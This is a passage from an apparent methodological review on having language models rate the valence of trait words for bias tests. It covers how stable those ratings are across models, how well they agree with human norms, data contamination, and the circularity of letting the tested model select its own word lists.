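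The second experiment gives some reason to expect smaller changes for words unrelated to social groups. Trait words may fall in between. "Tidy" has little to do with stereotypes about race, but "submissive" is one of the words in the gender and power test. The simplest solution is to use the same reasoning setting for the ratings and the test. A researcher who wants to compare settings can collect ratings with both and keep only the words that are on the same list each time.

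### Other studies that collected ratings

Among studies in which a model rates words, few report the prompt, the number of iterations and the cutoff and also use the resulting lists to test the same model. *Machine individuality* reports its prompts and number of ratings, but used the ratings to compare models. *Beyond BFI* had models sort words repeatedly, but the sorting was itself the personality test.

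In *Complex networks map test anxiety and wellbeing levels in students and ChatGPT* (2026), the ratings came after the association task. The study used GPT-oss, an OpenAI model, to simulate students. Each simulated student wrote up to three associations for each cue word, then rated the cue words and its own associations from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The ratings played no part in choosing the words for the task.

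*Cognitive networks reconstruct mindsets about STEM subjects and educational contexts* (2026) gives an exact rule for classifying words as positive, negative or neutral. It uses a Kruskal-Wallis test, which is based on ranks, to compare each word's ratings with those of all other words from the same group of raters. If p is below 0.1, the word is positive when its average rating is higher than that of the other words and negative when it is lower. All other words are neutral, including any with fewer than three ratings.

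This rule would not work well for self-rated norms. If most trait words in a pool average about 4.2 out of 5, a word that averages 3.6 could count as negative even though it is above the midpoint. The result also depends on the number of ratings. The researchers chose the 0.1 threshold because some groups were small, but a model can rate a word hundreds of times. With enough ratings, even a tiny difference becomes significant, so almost every word would be classed as positive or negative. A fixed cutoff on the average rating avoids this problem.

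Psychologists who study people often describe this step more fully. In *Social Collaboration Does Not Shape the Effects Caused by Self‐Encoding*, 31 volunteers rated 168 trait words on a nine-point scale. They resembled the participants in the main experiment but did not take part in it. The researchers kept 48 positive, 48 neutral and 48 negative words. In *Oxytocin facilitates valence-dependent valuation of social evaluation of the self*, 33 men rated 307 trait words from −4 to 4. The researchers chose 63 positive and 63 negative words that were about equally exciting or calming. Matching the lists only on strength and word frequency would not have controlled for how exciting or calming the words were.

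Some studies would be easier to interpret if the models had rated the words first. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) had four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, choose which of two qualities a future update to them should improve. Across all pairs of 32 qualities, honesty won 84.3% of its comparisons and pride won 9.7%. Yazan lists uncontrolled valence as a limitation because some qualities may have sounded better than others, although all had positive descriptions. Ratings from the same models would show how closely their choices follow valence. The ratings probably wouldn't explain everything, because Claude Sonnet 5 chose pride in 17.7% of comparisons when the update was for itself and 37.1% when it was for another AI assistant.

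## Ten models rating the same words: how stable valence ratings are

In *Machine individuality*, Valentin Kriegmair and Dirk Wulff measured how much of a rating depends on the word, how much on the model and how much on chance. They had ten models rate 107,083 words on 14 properties, including valence, how concrete a word is, how funny it is and whether it suggests men or women. Each model rated each word five times per property at temperature 1. That makes about 5.4 million ratings per property and, after exclusions, 74.9 million in total.

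All ten models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so other researchers can repeat the ratings on the same versions. They come from eight organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and have between 14 billion and 235 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Kriegmair and Wulff turned reasoning off in Alibaba's models and set it to low in OpenAI's, so the results describe ratings given with little or no reasoning. The results may not hold for the strongest commercial models, which the study left out.

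### Why the study asked about positivity and negativity separately

For most properties, Kriegmair and Wulff adapted the instructions that human raters had received. They couldn't do this for valence, because they wanted to compare the models with the NRC lexicon, whose raters compared words instead of using a scale. So they had the models rate each word's positivity and negativity separately from 0 to 3, and used the difference as its valence.

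The subtraction also reduces a common distortion, a model's tendency to choose high numbers whatever the question. Suppose this tendency adds half a point to the model's average ratings. A word that would otherwise get 2 for positivity and 1 for negativity gets 2.5 and 1.5, and the difference is still 1. The correction is weaker at the ends of the scale. If "honest" would otherwise get the maximum of 3 for positivity and 0 for negativity, only the negativity rating can rise, so its valence falls from 3 to 2.5.

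This tendency can be very strong. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire. Some items count towards a trait, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, and others count against it, such as "I keep my cool". People who agreed more with the first kind agreed less with the second, with a correlation of −0.82. Among the models, the correlation was +0.68, meaning that models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other. Across the five traits, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variation between models to a preference for one end of the scale, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item.

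A researcher who asks only how positive each word is can't tell this habit from a favourable view of the words. But asking both questions gives each valence score the random error of two answers.

### The four parts of a rating

Kriegmair and Wulff model the rating of word *i* by model *j* in iteration *k* as:

y<sub>ijk</sub> = μ + τ<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> + ι<sub>ij</sub> + ε<sub>ijk</sub>

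The first term, μ, is the average of all ratings. The other four explain why a particular rating differs from it:

- τ<sub>i</sub> is the view of the word that all the models share.
- β<sub>j</sub> is the model's general leniency, which raises or lowers its ratings of every word by the same amount.
- ι<sub>ij</sub> is the model's particular view of this word, beyond what the shared view and its leniency explain.
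- ε<sub>ijk</sub> is random noise, which changes from one iteration to the next.

In an invented example, the average of all ratings is 0.2, and the average for "ambitious" across models is 1.1 points higher. One model's ratings average 0.3 points above the overall average, but it tends to rate "ambitious" 0.4 points lower than these two differences predict. Its stable score for "ambitious" is then 0.2 + 1.1 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 1.2. If it rates the word 2 in one iteration, the other 0.8 is noise.

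To separate these parts, a researcher needs every model to rate every word. Otherwise, a model given more pleasant words would seem to rate words more positively in general. Each model must also rate each word more than once, because with a single rating the researcher couldn't distinguish a model's consistent tendency to rate "ambitious" unusually high or low from noise.

Kriegmair and Wulff estimated the variance of each of the four parts, then divided each estimate by the sum of all four to get that part's share of the total variance.

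### How far the models agreed

Differences in how the models rated particular words made up 4.8% of the variance for valence, the lowest share of the 14 properties. The average share was 16.9%. The share was 22.6% for arousal (how exciting or calming a word is) and 34.0% for gender association.

The 4.8% is small but too large to be due to chance. Kriegmair and Wulff simulated 100 sets of ratings for each property in which no model had a tendency to rate particular words differently from the other models. In the same analysis of these sets, such tendencies accounted for less than 0.033% of the variance.

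Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, found similarly high agreement about positivity when seven models from different companies scored 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions. The models all used the same definitions and scales. Their sentiment scores, which measure how positive or negative a call is, had an average correlation of 0.85 between models, the highest of 13 measures. Agreed-upon differences between calls accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores, compared with an average of 34.4% across the measures and 13% for the integrity of a company's culture.

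Earnings calls run to thousands of words, so the 74% can't be used to estimate the shared part of single-word ratings. But both studies suggest that models agree more on whether something is positive than on most other qualities. Models can also agree on an error, such as one caused by the wording of a shared prompt.

The close agreement weakens one reason for using self-rated norms. If models rate the valence of most words nearly the same way, another model's ratings will produce much the same list as the tested model's own. The choice of rater matters mainly for words that models rate differently.

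### The reliability of one model's average

The same shares determine how reliable one model's average over five ratings is. Leniency drops out of the calculation because it moves all of a model's words by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The stable differences between words come from the shared view and the model's particular view. Averaging five ratings divides the noise variance by five, so:

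reliability = (shared + particular) / (shared + particular + noise/5)

Kriegmair and Wulff describe valence as dominated by the shared part, without stating its size in the text. The particular part is 4.8%, which leaves 95.2% for the shared view, leniency and noise. If the shared view took 70%, leniency 5% and noise 20.2%, the reliability of a five-rating average would be:

(0.70 + 0.048) / (0.70 + 0.048 + 0.202/5) = 0.748 / 0.788 = 0.95

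The table gives the result for other ways of dividing the 95.2%.

| Shared view | Leniency | Noise | One rating | Mean of five | Mean of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47.6% | 0% | 47.6% | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 60% | 5% | 30.2% | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 70% | 5% | 20.2% | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 5% | 10.2% | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The first row shows the worst case if noise is no larger than the shared part. For a typical model in the study, the average of five valence ratings therefore has a reliability of at least about 0.85, and probably more. These values agree with the Spearman-Brown formula because they rest on the same assumptions.

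A single model's ratings could still be less reliable than this, because the calculation uses one noise level for all ten models. Researchers who have five ratings of every word from their own model can calculate its reliability directly. They should also check that the ratings differ between words, because a model that gives every word the same score is perfectly repeatable but useless for making lists.

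### Words near a cutoff

The 4.8% figure is for a vocabulary of more than 100,000 words, few of which are trait words. How well it applies to a short list depends on which words are on the list.

Suppose valence scores from −3 to 3 have a standard deviation of 1.5 across the whole data set, an invented but plausible value. Their variance is then 2.25. Differences in how the models rate particular words account for 4.8% of that, or 0.108, which gives a standard deviation of 0.33 points. A difference of that size won't put "honest" on the negative list, but it could easily move a word from 1.4 to 1.6, past a cutoff of 1.5.

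The models probably disagree more about some words than others. Models that all rate "cruel" at or near −3 have little room to disagree about it. If they agreed perfectly on 80% of words, the variance on the other 20% would be five times the average across all words, and the standard deviation there would be 0.73 points.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar concentration of disagreement in a different task. Three models judged whether other models' answers were safe. About 94% of the answers were safe, most of them clearly so, and the models disagreed mainly about the 6% that were borderline.

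The share also rises when the words' shared scores are close together. If those scores were spread evenly between 1 and 2, their variance would be 1/12, or 0.083, which is less than the 0.108 from the models' particular views. The particular views would then account for more of the variance than the shared scores, even though the amount of disagreement per word had not changed. Kriegmair and Wulff have published their raw ratings, so a researcher could test this by repeating their analysis on trait words, and then on trait words near the cutoff.

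Leniency doesn't affect reliability, but it does affect which words pass a fixed cutoff. A model that adds 0.3 to every rating will put more words above a cutoff of 1.5. Choosing the 50 highest-rated words avoids this problem, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change their order. Boustanifar and Mansouri found a similar contrast when they averaged scores across their seven models. The ranking of calls met a common reliability standard of 0.80 for ten of the 13 measures, but the scores themselves met it for only five.

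Boustanifar and Mansouri collected models' reports of how sure they were of each rating, but these didn't help identify doubtful words to drop. Most of the reported confidence values were close to the same, and models agreed no better on ratings for which both reported high confidence.

### What one prompt leaves out

Kriegmair and Wulff used a single wording for each scale, so their equation has no term for wording. The shared view therefore includes any effect the wording has on all models, and a model's particular view includes any effect the wording has on that model's rating of one word.

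Messing compared several wordings in his analysis of safety judgements. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the benchmark's average score, but differences in how wording affected each judge accounted for another 12.4%. A change of wording may therefore have little effect on the average across a group of models and still shift one model's ratings. Self-rated norms come from a single model, so the shift is not averaged out across models.

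More repetition would have made the safety benchmark only slightly more precise. Messing estimates that going from one prompt and one judge to three of each, with no repeated ratings, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repetitions with the same three judges would cost 120 times as much as the original design and lower the error by only another 5%. A researcher making self-rated norms can add prompts but not judges, because ratings from other models would not be self-ratings.

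### Averaged ratings and single answers

Averaging five ratings at temperature 1, instead of taking one at temperature 0, raised the models' mean correlation with human ratings by 0.032. The gain is modest, given that each model's average correlation with human ratings was between 0.48 and 0.67.

The comparison changes the temperature and the number of ratings together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Comparing one rating at temperature 1 with the average of five would isolate the effect of averaging, and the study's data already contain the ratings needed. A single rating at temperature 1 might well do worse than the temperature-0 answer, because its random noise hasn't been averaged out.

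The gain probably comes partly from the finer distinctions that averages allow. A single valence score can take only seven values, the whole numbers from −3 to 3, so thousands of the 107,083 words must tie. The average of five scores can take 31 values, so "ambitious" can fall between "tidy" and "kind" when a single score would tie it with one of them.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports similar results for models that grade written answers. The average of several sampled grades correlated better with human judges than the median or the most common grade did, and all three did better than a single deterministic grade. The average may do best because it keeps information about how often the model chose each grade.

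The 0.032 gain is a mean over all 14 properties, so the gain for valence could be larger or smaller. Self-rated norms aren't meant to match human ratings, so for them the result matters mostly as a sign that the averages contain information about words that a single temperature-0 answer loses.

### What the gender ratings could mean for bias tests

For gender association, the models rated each word from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine), with 4 for neither. Rating patterns specific to individual models made up 34.0% of the variance, so the pattern shared across models made up at most 66%. Even without noise, two models' gender ratings would on average correlate at no more than 0.66/(0.66 + 0.34), or 0.66. The same limit for valence is 0.95.

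The vocabulary may explain part of the high share. Most words, such as "spoon", have little to do with gender, so the models have few large differences between words to agree on. If one model rates ordinary objects as slightly masculine and another doesn't, that difference could account for much of the variance even if both agree about "motherly". But gender also seems harder for models in other ways. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) compared several models' ratings with human ratings, and the models generally matched people less well on gender than on valence.

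Kriegmair and Wulff didn't run a bias test, so any consequence for tests of gender bias is an inference. If a test uses masculine and feminine words as its two categories, a list made from one model's gender ratings may not fit another model. The two models would then get different scores partly because of the list.

A test with positive and negative words could have a less obvious problem if the model associates more of the positive words with women. Suppose it associates five of the eight positive words, such as "gentle" and "caring", with women, but only two of the eight negative ones. It writes "Julia" beside every word it associates with women and "Ben" beside the rest, whether the word is positive or negative. "Julia" then gets 5/8 of the positive words and "Ben" gets 6/8 of the negative ones, for a score of 5/8 + 6/8 − 1 = 0.38. The researcher's choice of words produces this score,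 even though it looks like a preference for women.

To prevent this, the researcher could have the tested model rate each word's gender association as well as its valence, and match the two lists on both. Another model's gender ratings would be a poor substitute, given how much models differ. But matching can hide a bias. If a model associates "brilliant" with masculinity, a gender-bias test should detect that association, and replacing the word with one the model rates as gender-neutral would remove the evidence. Running the test with both matched and unmatched lists would show how much matching changes the score.

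## How closely model valence ratings match human ratings of words and traits

A large difference between a model's own valence ratings and human ratings may mean that the model misread the question or reversed the scale. Researchers usually check for these errors by comparing the two sets of ratings, which don't have to match exactly.

### Single words and short expressions

In 2024, Martínez and colleagues compared ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o with three tables of human ratings. They asked the model how reading each word makes a person feel, from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive). Its answers correlated at 0.90 with Warriner's table, 0.87 with the NRC lexicon and 0.93 with the Glasgow norms. These correlations are about as high as those among the three human tables (0.86 to 0.92).

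GPT-4o did worse on arousal, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.81, but the human tables also correlate less with each other on arousal (0.54 to 0.68). A researcher who matches two word lists on a model's arousal ratings can expect a looser match than on valence.

Smaller models may not do as well as GPT-4o. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* gave eight models the questions that people had answered for the Glasgow norms. It charts the correlations between model and human ratings but doesn't give exact figures. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini came closest to people overall, and most models had room to improve. Some barely distinguished words that people rate very differently. For example, people rated the concreteness of "bicycle" at 6.81 and "bid" at 3.42, while Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, rated them at 4.73 and 4.50. If a model's valence ratings were bunched together like this, few words would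 fall beyond any cutoff a researcher chose.

Ogg and colleagues repeated earlier human studies with five models, running each 20 times at temperature 1. They kept close to the original questions but also told the models to use the full range of the scale. GPT-4o's average valence ratings correlated at 0.90 with those in ANEW, a 1999 table of word ratings, and at 0.89 with human ratings of a set of pictures.

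### Less variation than in human ratings

In the study by Ogg and colleagues, a model's repeated ratings varied less than people's, which can hide disagreement about a word. Suppose ten people rate "obedient" from −3 to 3. Five think of a well-behaved child and give it 2, and five think of someone who never questions orders and give it −2. The average is 0, and the standard deviation of 2.1 shows that people disagree about the word. A model that answers 1 ten times has a standard deviation of 0, which shows no sign of that disagreement. Researchers who want to leave out divisive words therefore need human ratings.

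Less variation isn't always a drawback, because some of the variation between people comes from carelessness. In the Bamberg study described below, the researchers had to exclude about a quarter of the people who finished the rating task.

The difference in variation may also explain why models' average ratings tend to be more extreme. Martínez and colleagues point out that a human norm averages several people's ratings, and few people choose the ends of the scale. If nine people give "honest" a 3 and one gives it a 1, the average is 2.8, while a model can give it a 3 every time. With a fixed cutoff of 2.9, the word would pass on the model's ratings but fail on the human ones.

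### The Bamberg study of person descriptors

General vocabularies contain few trait words, so the most relevant evidence comes from studies of words that describe people. The largest comparison of model and human ratings for these words is in *Properties of Person Descriptors in the Natural German Language* (Leistner, Hommel and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers collected the words by asking 187 people to describe themselves and four others: one they knew well and liked, one they knew well and disliked, and two they knew less well, one of whom they liked. After removing unsuitable words, such as physical descriptions and unclear terms, they had 876 German descriptors. Another 456 people rated about 175 descriptors each on one of six properties. About 15 people rated each word's social desirability, from 0 (extremely negative) to 100 (extremely positive).

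GPT-4o rated every word 15 times, using the same instructions and scale as the human raters. Its average ratings correlated at 0.95 with the human averages. Random error in the two sets of ratings explains little of the gap between 0.95 and a perfect correlation. Two measures can be expected to correlate at most at the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is 0.99 here because the reliabilities are 0.98 for people and almost 1 for GPT-4o.

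GPT-4o also reproduced the overall balance of the words, rating 56.5% of them on the negative side of the scale, compared with 56.3% for people. But its ratings were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 31.9 points versus 27.6 for people. Its highest- and lowest-rated words also differed from people's. People gave their highest ratings to "trustworthy", "reliable" and "respectful", while GPT-4o's top three, in translation, were "role-model", "kind-hearted" and "stunning". "Stunning" is clearly positive but has little to do with character, so a researcher using GPT-4o's highest-rated words would have to remove it by hand.

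The model did much worse on the other five properties. The correlations between its ratings and people's ranged from 0.67 for observability (how easily others can see a trait) to 0.23 for abstractness. It also seemed to confuse how common a trait is with how good it is. GPT-4o's ratings of how many people a word applies to correlated at 0.66 with people's answers to the same question, but at 0.70 with their ratings of social desirability. These results are a reason to be careful about using a model's ratings to match positive and negative lists on anything other than valence.

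Leistner and colleagues also tested a smaller model that Hommel had fine-tuned on human desirability ratings from 14 studies. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.92 for 369 descriptors from its training data but at only 0.65 for 505 new ones. Among the new descriptors, it rated positive ones as more extreme than negative ones, while people did the reverse. The researchers suggest that its ratings sometimes reflected sentiment, which it was originally trained to classify, rather than desirability.

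Zero on this model's scale was the score of the average word in its training data, which was slightly negative, so zero wasn't neutral. The researchers reset neutral to the average score of the 30 words that people had rated closest to 50. Anyone who sorts words by such scores also has to choose a neutral point, and the choice can change which list a middling word is on.

### Newer models and English trait words

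Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, found that average desirability ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. They drew 100 adjectives at random from a table of 500 English trait words that people had rated. Each model rated each adjective ten times, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable) for an adult. They ran this check because they needed desirability ratings for a personality questionnaire that asks models to choose between equally flattering statements.

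The models had to give their own opinion, whereas the people had judged what society finds desirable. This slight difference in the questions may account for some of the remaining disagreement.

On 100 personality statements, such as "Respect others", the two models' average ratings correlated at 0.993. The adjectives and the statements aren't directly comparable, but the figures suggest that the models' ratings are closer to each other than to people's ratings. If so, agreement between models is poor evidence that their ratings are human-like.

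| Study | Model | Items | Question | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez and colleagues | GPT-4o | 13,914 English words | How it makes a person feel, 1–9 | 0.90 |
| Martínez and colleagues | GPT-4o | 96 English expressions | How it makes a person feel, 1–9 | 0.95 |
| Ogg and colleagues | GPT-4o | English words from ANEW | Valence, as in the human study | 0.90 |
| Leistner and colleagues | GPT-4o | 876 German descriptors | Extremely negative to extremely positive, 0–100 | 0.95 |
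| Okada and colleagues | GPT-5 | 100 English trait adjectives | How desirable for an adult, 1–9 | 0.95 |
| Okada and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 English trait adjectives | How desirable for an adult, 1–9 | 0.95 |

Most trait words are clearly good or clearly bad, and a wide spread of ratings raises a correlation even when the errors stay the same size. The higher correlations for trait words therefore don't show that models understand them better than other words.

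### What a correlation of 0.95 can hide

Pearson's correlation, the usual measure, depends mostly on words whose ratings are far from the average. In this invented example, people and a model rate eight words from −3 to 3.

| Word | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| honest | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| kind | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| reliable | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| ambitious | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| obedient | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| lazy | −1.9 | −2.2 |
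| dishonest | −2.5 | −2.8 |
| cruel | −2.7 | −3.0 |

The correlation is 0.96, even though people and the model disagree about whether "ambitious" and "obedient" are positive or negative. Calculating it involves multiplying each word's distance from the average human rating by its distance from the average model rating, then adding up the products. Both averages are close to zero, so "cruel" adds about 8.1 to the total (−2.7 × −3.0), while "ambitious" subtracts only about 0.4.

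*Psycholinguistic Word Features* recommends also reporting Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks and so gives extreme words less weight. It wouldn't help here because the two middle words have only swapped neighbouring ranks, so Spearman's correlation is still 0.98.

The swap would change the score in a bias test. Suppose the model writes one group's name beside the four words it rates as positive and the other group's name beside the remaining four. Its score is 1 with its own lists but 3/4 + 3/4 − 1 = 0.5 with the human lists.

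The Bamberg results give a rough idea of how often GPT-4o could rate a real word below 50 when people rate it above 50. If GPT-4o's ratings have a standard deviation of 31.9 and correlate at 0.95 with people's, the part that the human ratings don't predict has a standard deviation of 31.9 × √(1 − 0.95²), or about 10 points. Suppose these errors follow a normal distribution and are equally large for all words. GPT-4o then has about a 13% chance of rating a word below 50 if people rate it at 60, and about a 28% chance if they rate it at 55. Among words spread evenly between 35 and 65 in the human ratings, the correlation would be only about 0.69. The errors are probably largest in the middle of the scale, as with disagreement between models.

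Two sets of human ratings can also disagree on individual words despite a high overall correlation. The 500-word table from which Okada and colleagues took their adjectives has separate ratings for valence and social desirability. The two correlate at 0.99, yet eight words are positive on one and negative on the other. These include "eccentric" and "introverted", which raters found mildly positive but thought society considered undesirable.

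A researcher comparing a model's lists with human ratings should therefore report how many and which words switch between positive and negative, as well as the correlation.

### Whether models have already seen the human ratings

The tables of human ratings were online when OpenAI trained GPT-4o, so the model may have learned some of the ratings from them. This would be data contamination, which means testing a model on data it was trained on. The high correlations could then partly reflect memorized ratings and might be lower for words without published ratings.

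Hommel's fine-tuned model matched human ratings much less closely on new words, which shows how large the effect of training on the ratings can be. But that model was trained directly to reproduce the ratings, whereas for GPT-4o they would have been a small part of a vast collection of text. Leistner and colleagues couldn't check which descriptors were in GPT-4o's training data, and assumed that all of them were.

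The correlations in the Martínez study are some evidence against GPT-4o simply copying published ratings. The study includes an older model that other researchers had fine-tuned on Warriner's table. That model's ratings correlated at 0.97 with Warriner's, but at only 0.91 with the Glasgow norms and 0.86 with the NRC lexicon. GPT-4o, by contrast, matched Warriner's table slightly less well than the Glasgow norms. It could still have learned from several tables at once.

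Martínez and colleagues also tested expressions that had no published valence ratings. A program sorted familiar expressions into eight bands by GPT-4o's estimates and drew 12 at random from each. Sixteen Americans, eight women and eight men, then rated the 96 expressions. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with GPT-4o's, which was raised in part by sampling evenly across the scale. The result shows that the model can rate new expressions well, but it doesn't prove that the model made no use of published ratings, because it could infer a high rating for "summer vacation" from the high rating for "vacation".

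Trait words are harder to test this way because researchers have already collected ratings for so many. *The Content, Structure, and History of English Trait Words* alone provides human ratings for 2,847. Of the 876 descriptors in the Bamberg data, 413 already had ratings from an earlier German study, so a researcher could check whether GPT-4o matches people better on those words than on the others. A researcher could also collect new ratings for short descriptions, such as "returns what she borrows", which are unlikely to have published ratings.

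Contamination causes a different problem for self-rated norms. If a model rates "meek" by reproducing a published rating from its training data, its rating may match the human one perfectly but still poorly predict how the model uses the word in other tasks.

### Whose judgments the human norms represent

Every human norm is an average over a particular group. Warriner's raters lived in the United States, and the Glasgow norms come from 829 members of one university community. In the Bamberg study, most of the raters came through Facebook, and about three-quarters were women. Leistner and colleagues consider GPT-4o a workable substitute for human raters of social desirability, but only for the Western, educated groups that psychologists usually study.

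An average rating may not describe any one group well. In Warriner's data, men rated sexual words more positively than women did. GPT-4o placed expressions such as "sex talk" and "love affair" near the middle of the valence scale. Those ratings could be fair averages and still be too low for men and too high for women.

Trait words about tradition may be especially sensitive to the choice of raters. *The Content, Structure, and History of English Trait Words* grouped traits into four broad factors and found that valence was more closely related to communion (roughly, warmth towards others) than to traditionalism. People mostly agree that it is better to be kind than cruel, but whether they prefer obedience to rebellion probably depends more on who is answering.

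Most of the evidence is still from English, though evidence from other languages is growing. Conde and colleagues got their best results in English, and sometimes found that an English prompt worked better for words in another language. *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* used a German valence prompt with a 1-to-7 scale and had six sets of human ratings for comparison. *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor on Words* had GPT-4 rate words unique to Singapore English, then tested whether its ratings predicted people's responses to those words as well as human ratings did. Such a test can show whether a model's ratings are useful, as well as whether they resemble people's.

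### Checking a model's ratings

Conde and colleagues advise against publishing any model-generated norms without checking them against human ratings. They suggest using at least two sets of human ratings where possible, because the agreement between those sets shows what a good result would be.

They recommend repeating the check for every model version, since newer models aren't always better. In their work, GPT-4.5's ratings matched human ratings less closely than GPT-4o's did. They also warn that people who rate words online may be using a chatbot. One sign is that a participant's ratings correlate more strongly with a popular model's than with other participants'.

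New human ratings for a short list of trait words needn't cost much. Martínez and colleagues paid each of their 16 raters $3, or $48 in total, for a survey of 96 expressions that took about ten minutes. A researcher could run a similar survey on all the words in the two finished lists and the candidates closest to the cutoff.

Conde and colleagues currently recommend using a model's ratings only to supplement human ones, never for words that no one has rated. This is sensible for norms that stand in for people's judgments, but norms meant to capture the model's own ratings need a looser rule. If a model rates "meek" as positive and people rate it as negative, the researcher should first check whether the disagreement persists when she rewords the prompt. If it does, she can keep the model's rating and report the human one beside it, because the purpose is to learn how the model rates the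 word.

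## When the rated model is also the tested model: the circularity problem

Self-rated norms can be criticized as circular because the model being tested helps define the standard by which it is judged. The researcher uses the model's ratings to determine which words count as positive, then uses those words to test the same model for bias. How much this matters depends on what she does with the ratings.

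A researcher can use the model's ratings to check a word list she fixed in advance, as Apsel and Jones did with their eight verbs. The ratings then can't change the bias score, because the words and their categories stay the same whatever the model answers. A faulty rating might still lead her to misread the score, but readers can look at the same numbers and disagree with her. However, if she drops words that fail the check, she is using the ratings to select the list.

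Using the ratings to select words is riskier because errors in the ratings can then change the test score. Most errors won't, because only those that move a word across a cutoff will.

The risk is greatest when the ratings are the outcome, for example when a researcher asks a model how positively it views several groups and reports the answers. Any error in the ratings is then also an error in the finding. If the researcher also explains those ratings using other answers from the same model, the two sets of answers may agree only because they share an error.

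### How selection can create a bias

In this invented example, a researcher has ten positive traits. In an association test, the model would write group A's name beside five of them and group B's name beside the other five. The researcher has the model rate the traits from −3 to 3 and keeps those with a mean rating of at least 1.5.

| Trait | Group the model links it to | Mean rating | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
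| brave | A | 2.1 | yes |
| logical | A | 2.0 | yes |
| confident | A | 1.9 | yes |
| decisive | A | 1.8 | yes |
| organised | A | 1.7 | yes |
| kind | B | 2.5 | yes |
| gentle | B | 1.4 | no |
| patient | B | 1.4 | no |
| modest | B | 1.3 | no |
| tactful | B | 1.3 | no |

If the test uses all ten traits and ten negative words that the model splits evenly between the groups, the score is 5/10 + 5/10 − 1 = 0. The selected list has five traits linked to A and one linked to B. If the researcher pairs these six traits with six negative words, again split evenly, the score is 5/6 + 3/6 − 1 = 0.33, even though the model's associations are the same in both tests.

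Repeating the association test doesn't reveal the problem. If the model pairs the words the same way each time, 50 iterations give 50 scores of 0.33 with a standard error of zero, which looks like overwhelming evidence of bias.

A lopsided list can arise by chance. There are 210 ways to choose six of the ten traits. Of these, 100 have three traits from each side and score 0, another 100 have a four-to-two split and score 0.17 in one direction or the other, and the last 10 have a five-to-one split and score 0.33. So even if the ratings had nothing to do with the groups, just over half of the possible lists would show some bias. The typical size of this chance score (its root mean square) is 0.14. It falls to about 0.04 if the researcher selects 60 traits from a balanced pool of 100.

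Longer lists don't help if the model consistently rates B's traits lower. It could do so for three reasons, and the score of 0.33 is the same in each case. The prompt might be the cause, since "patient" is perhaps more of a description than a word of praise. The model might rate these traits as less desirable, whoever has them. Or it might rate them lower because it associates them with group B, in which case the ratings already contain the bias that the test is supposed to measure.

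The cutoff also exaggerates a modest difference. A's traits average 1.9 and B's average 1.58. If the researcher kept all ten traits and weighted each by its rating, A would get 9.5 of the 17.4 points, or 55%, and the score would be only 0.05. Lowering the cutoff from 1.5 to 1.25 would include every trait and return the score to 0.

### How selection can hide a bias

Selection can also remove the words that would have revealed a bias. Suppose the model links seven of ten positive traits to group A and three to group B, and splits the negative words evenly. The score is 7/10 + 5/10 − 1 = 0.2. Four of A's seven traits are "civilised", "articulate", "law-abiding" and "hard-working", words that people have often used to praise one group at another's expense. A model trained to avoid stereotypes might rate these words near the middle of the scale. If all four miss the cutoff, three traits remain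 on each side and the score is 3/6 + 3/6 − 1 = 0. The model may still link the four words to group A when it writes about people, because the training may have changed only its ratings.

Even when the word list is fixed, the tested model can affect which words count toward its score. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, models sometimes left a word unassigned or assigned it to both targets, and the researchers excluded that word from the score. In their example, 12 of the 15 remaining words fit the expected pattern, a proportion of 0.8, compared with 0.75 if all 16 original words were counted. Excluding one word makes little difference, but a model that regularly skips the most sensitive words could look less biased than it is.

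A simple precaution is to run the association test on all the candidate words, including those that missed the cutoff. In the first example, the researcher would see that all four rejected traits were linked to group B.

### Why separate data don't always help

A related mistake in statistics is circular analysis, or "double dipping", which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data first to choose what to test and then to test it. For example, researchers might find that a treatment doesn't change the average activity of a group of neurons, then divide the neurons by how active they were at the start. Activity will tend to rise in the least active neurons and fall in the most active ones, only because some of the starting values were unusually low or high by chance.

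The effect can be large. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for research on brain scans, simulated 160 samples in two classes, each with 20,000 random features. The classes did not differ, so no program should have sorted them with more than about 50% accuracy. When the researchers used all the samples to choose the most promising features, accuracy was 91%. When they used only the training samples to choose them, accuracy fell to between 45% and 56%.

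Using data twice, or "double dipping", isn't always wrong. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to blanket bans on it and cites a narrower rule from Kriegeskorte and colleagues, under which double dipping invalidates a test when the result would depend on the selection rule even if there were no real effect. For self-rated norms, this suggests checking whether a word's rating is related to the group the model links it to. If the two are unrelated, selection adds only chance error, which shrinks as the lists get longer.

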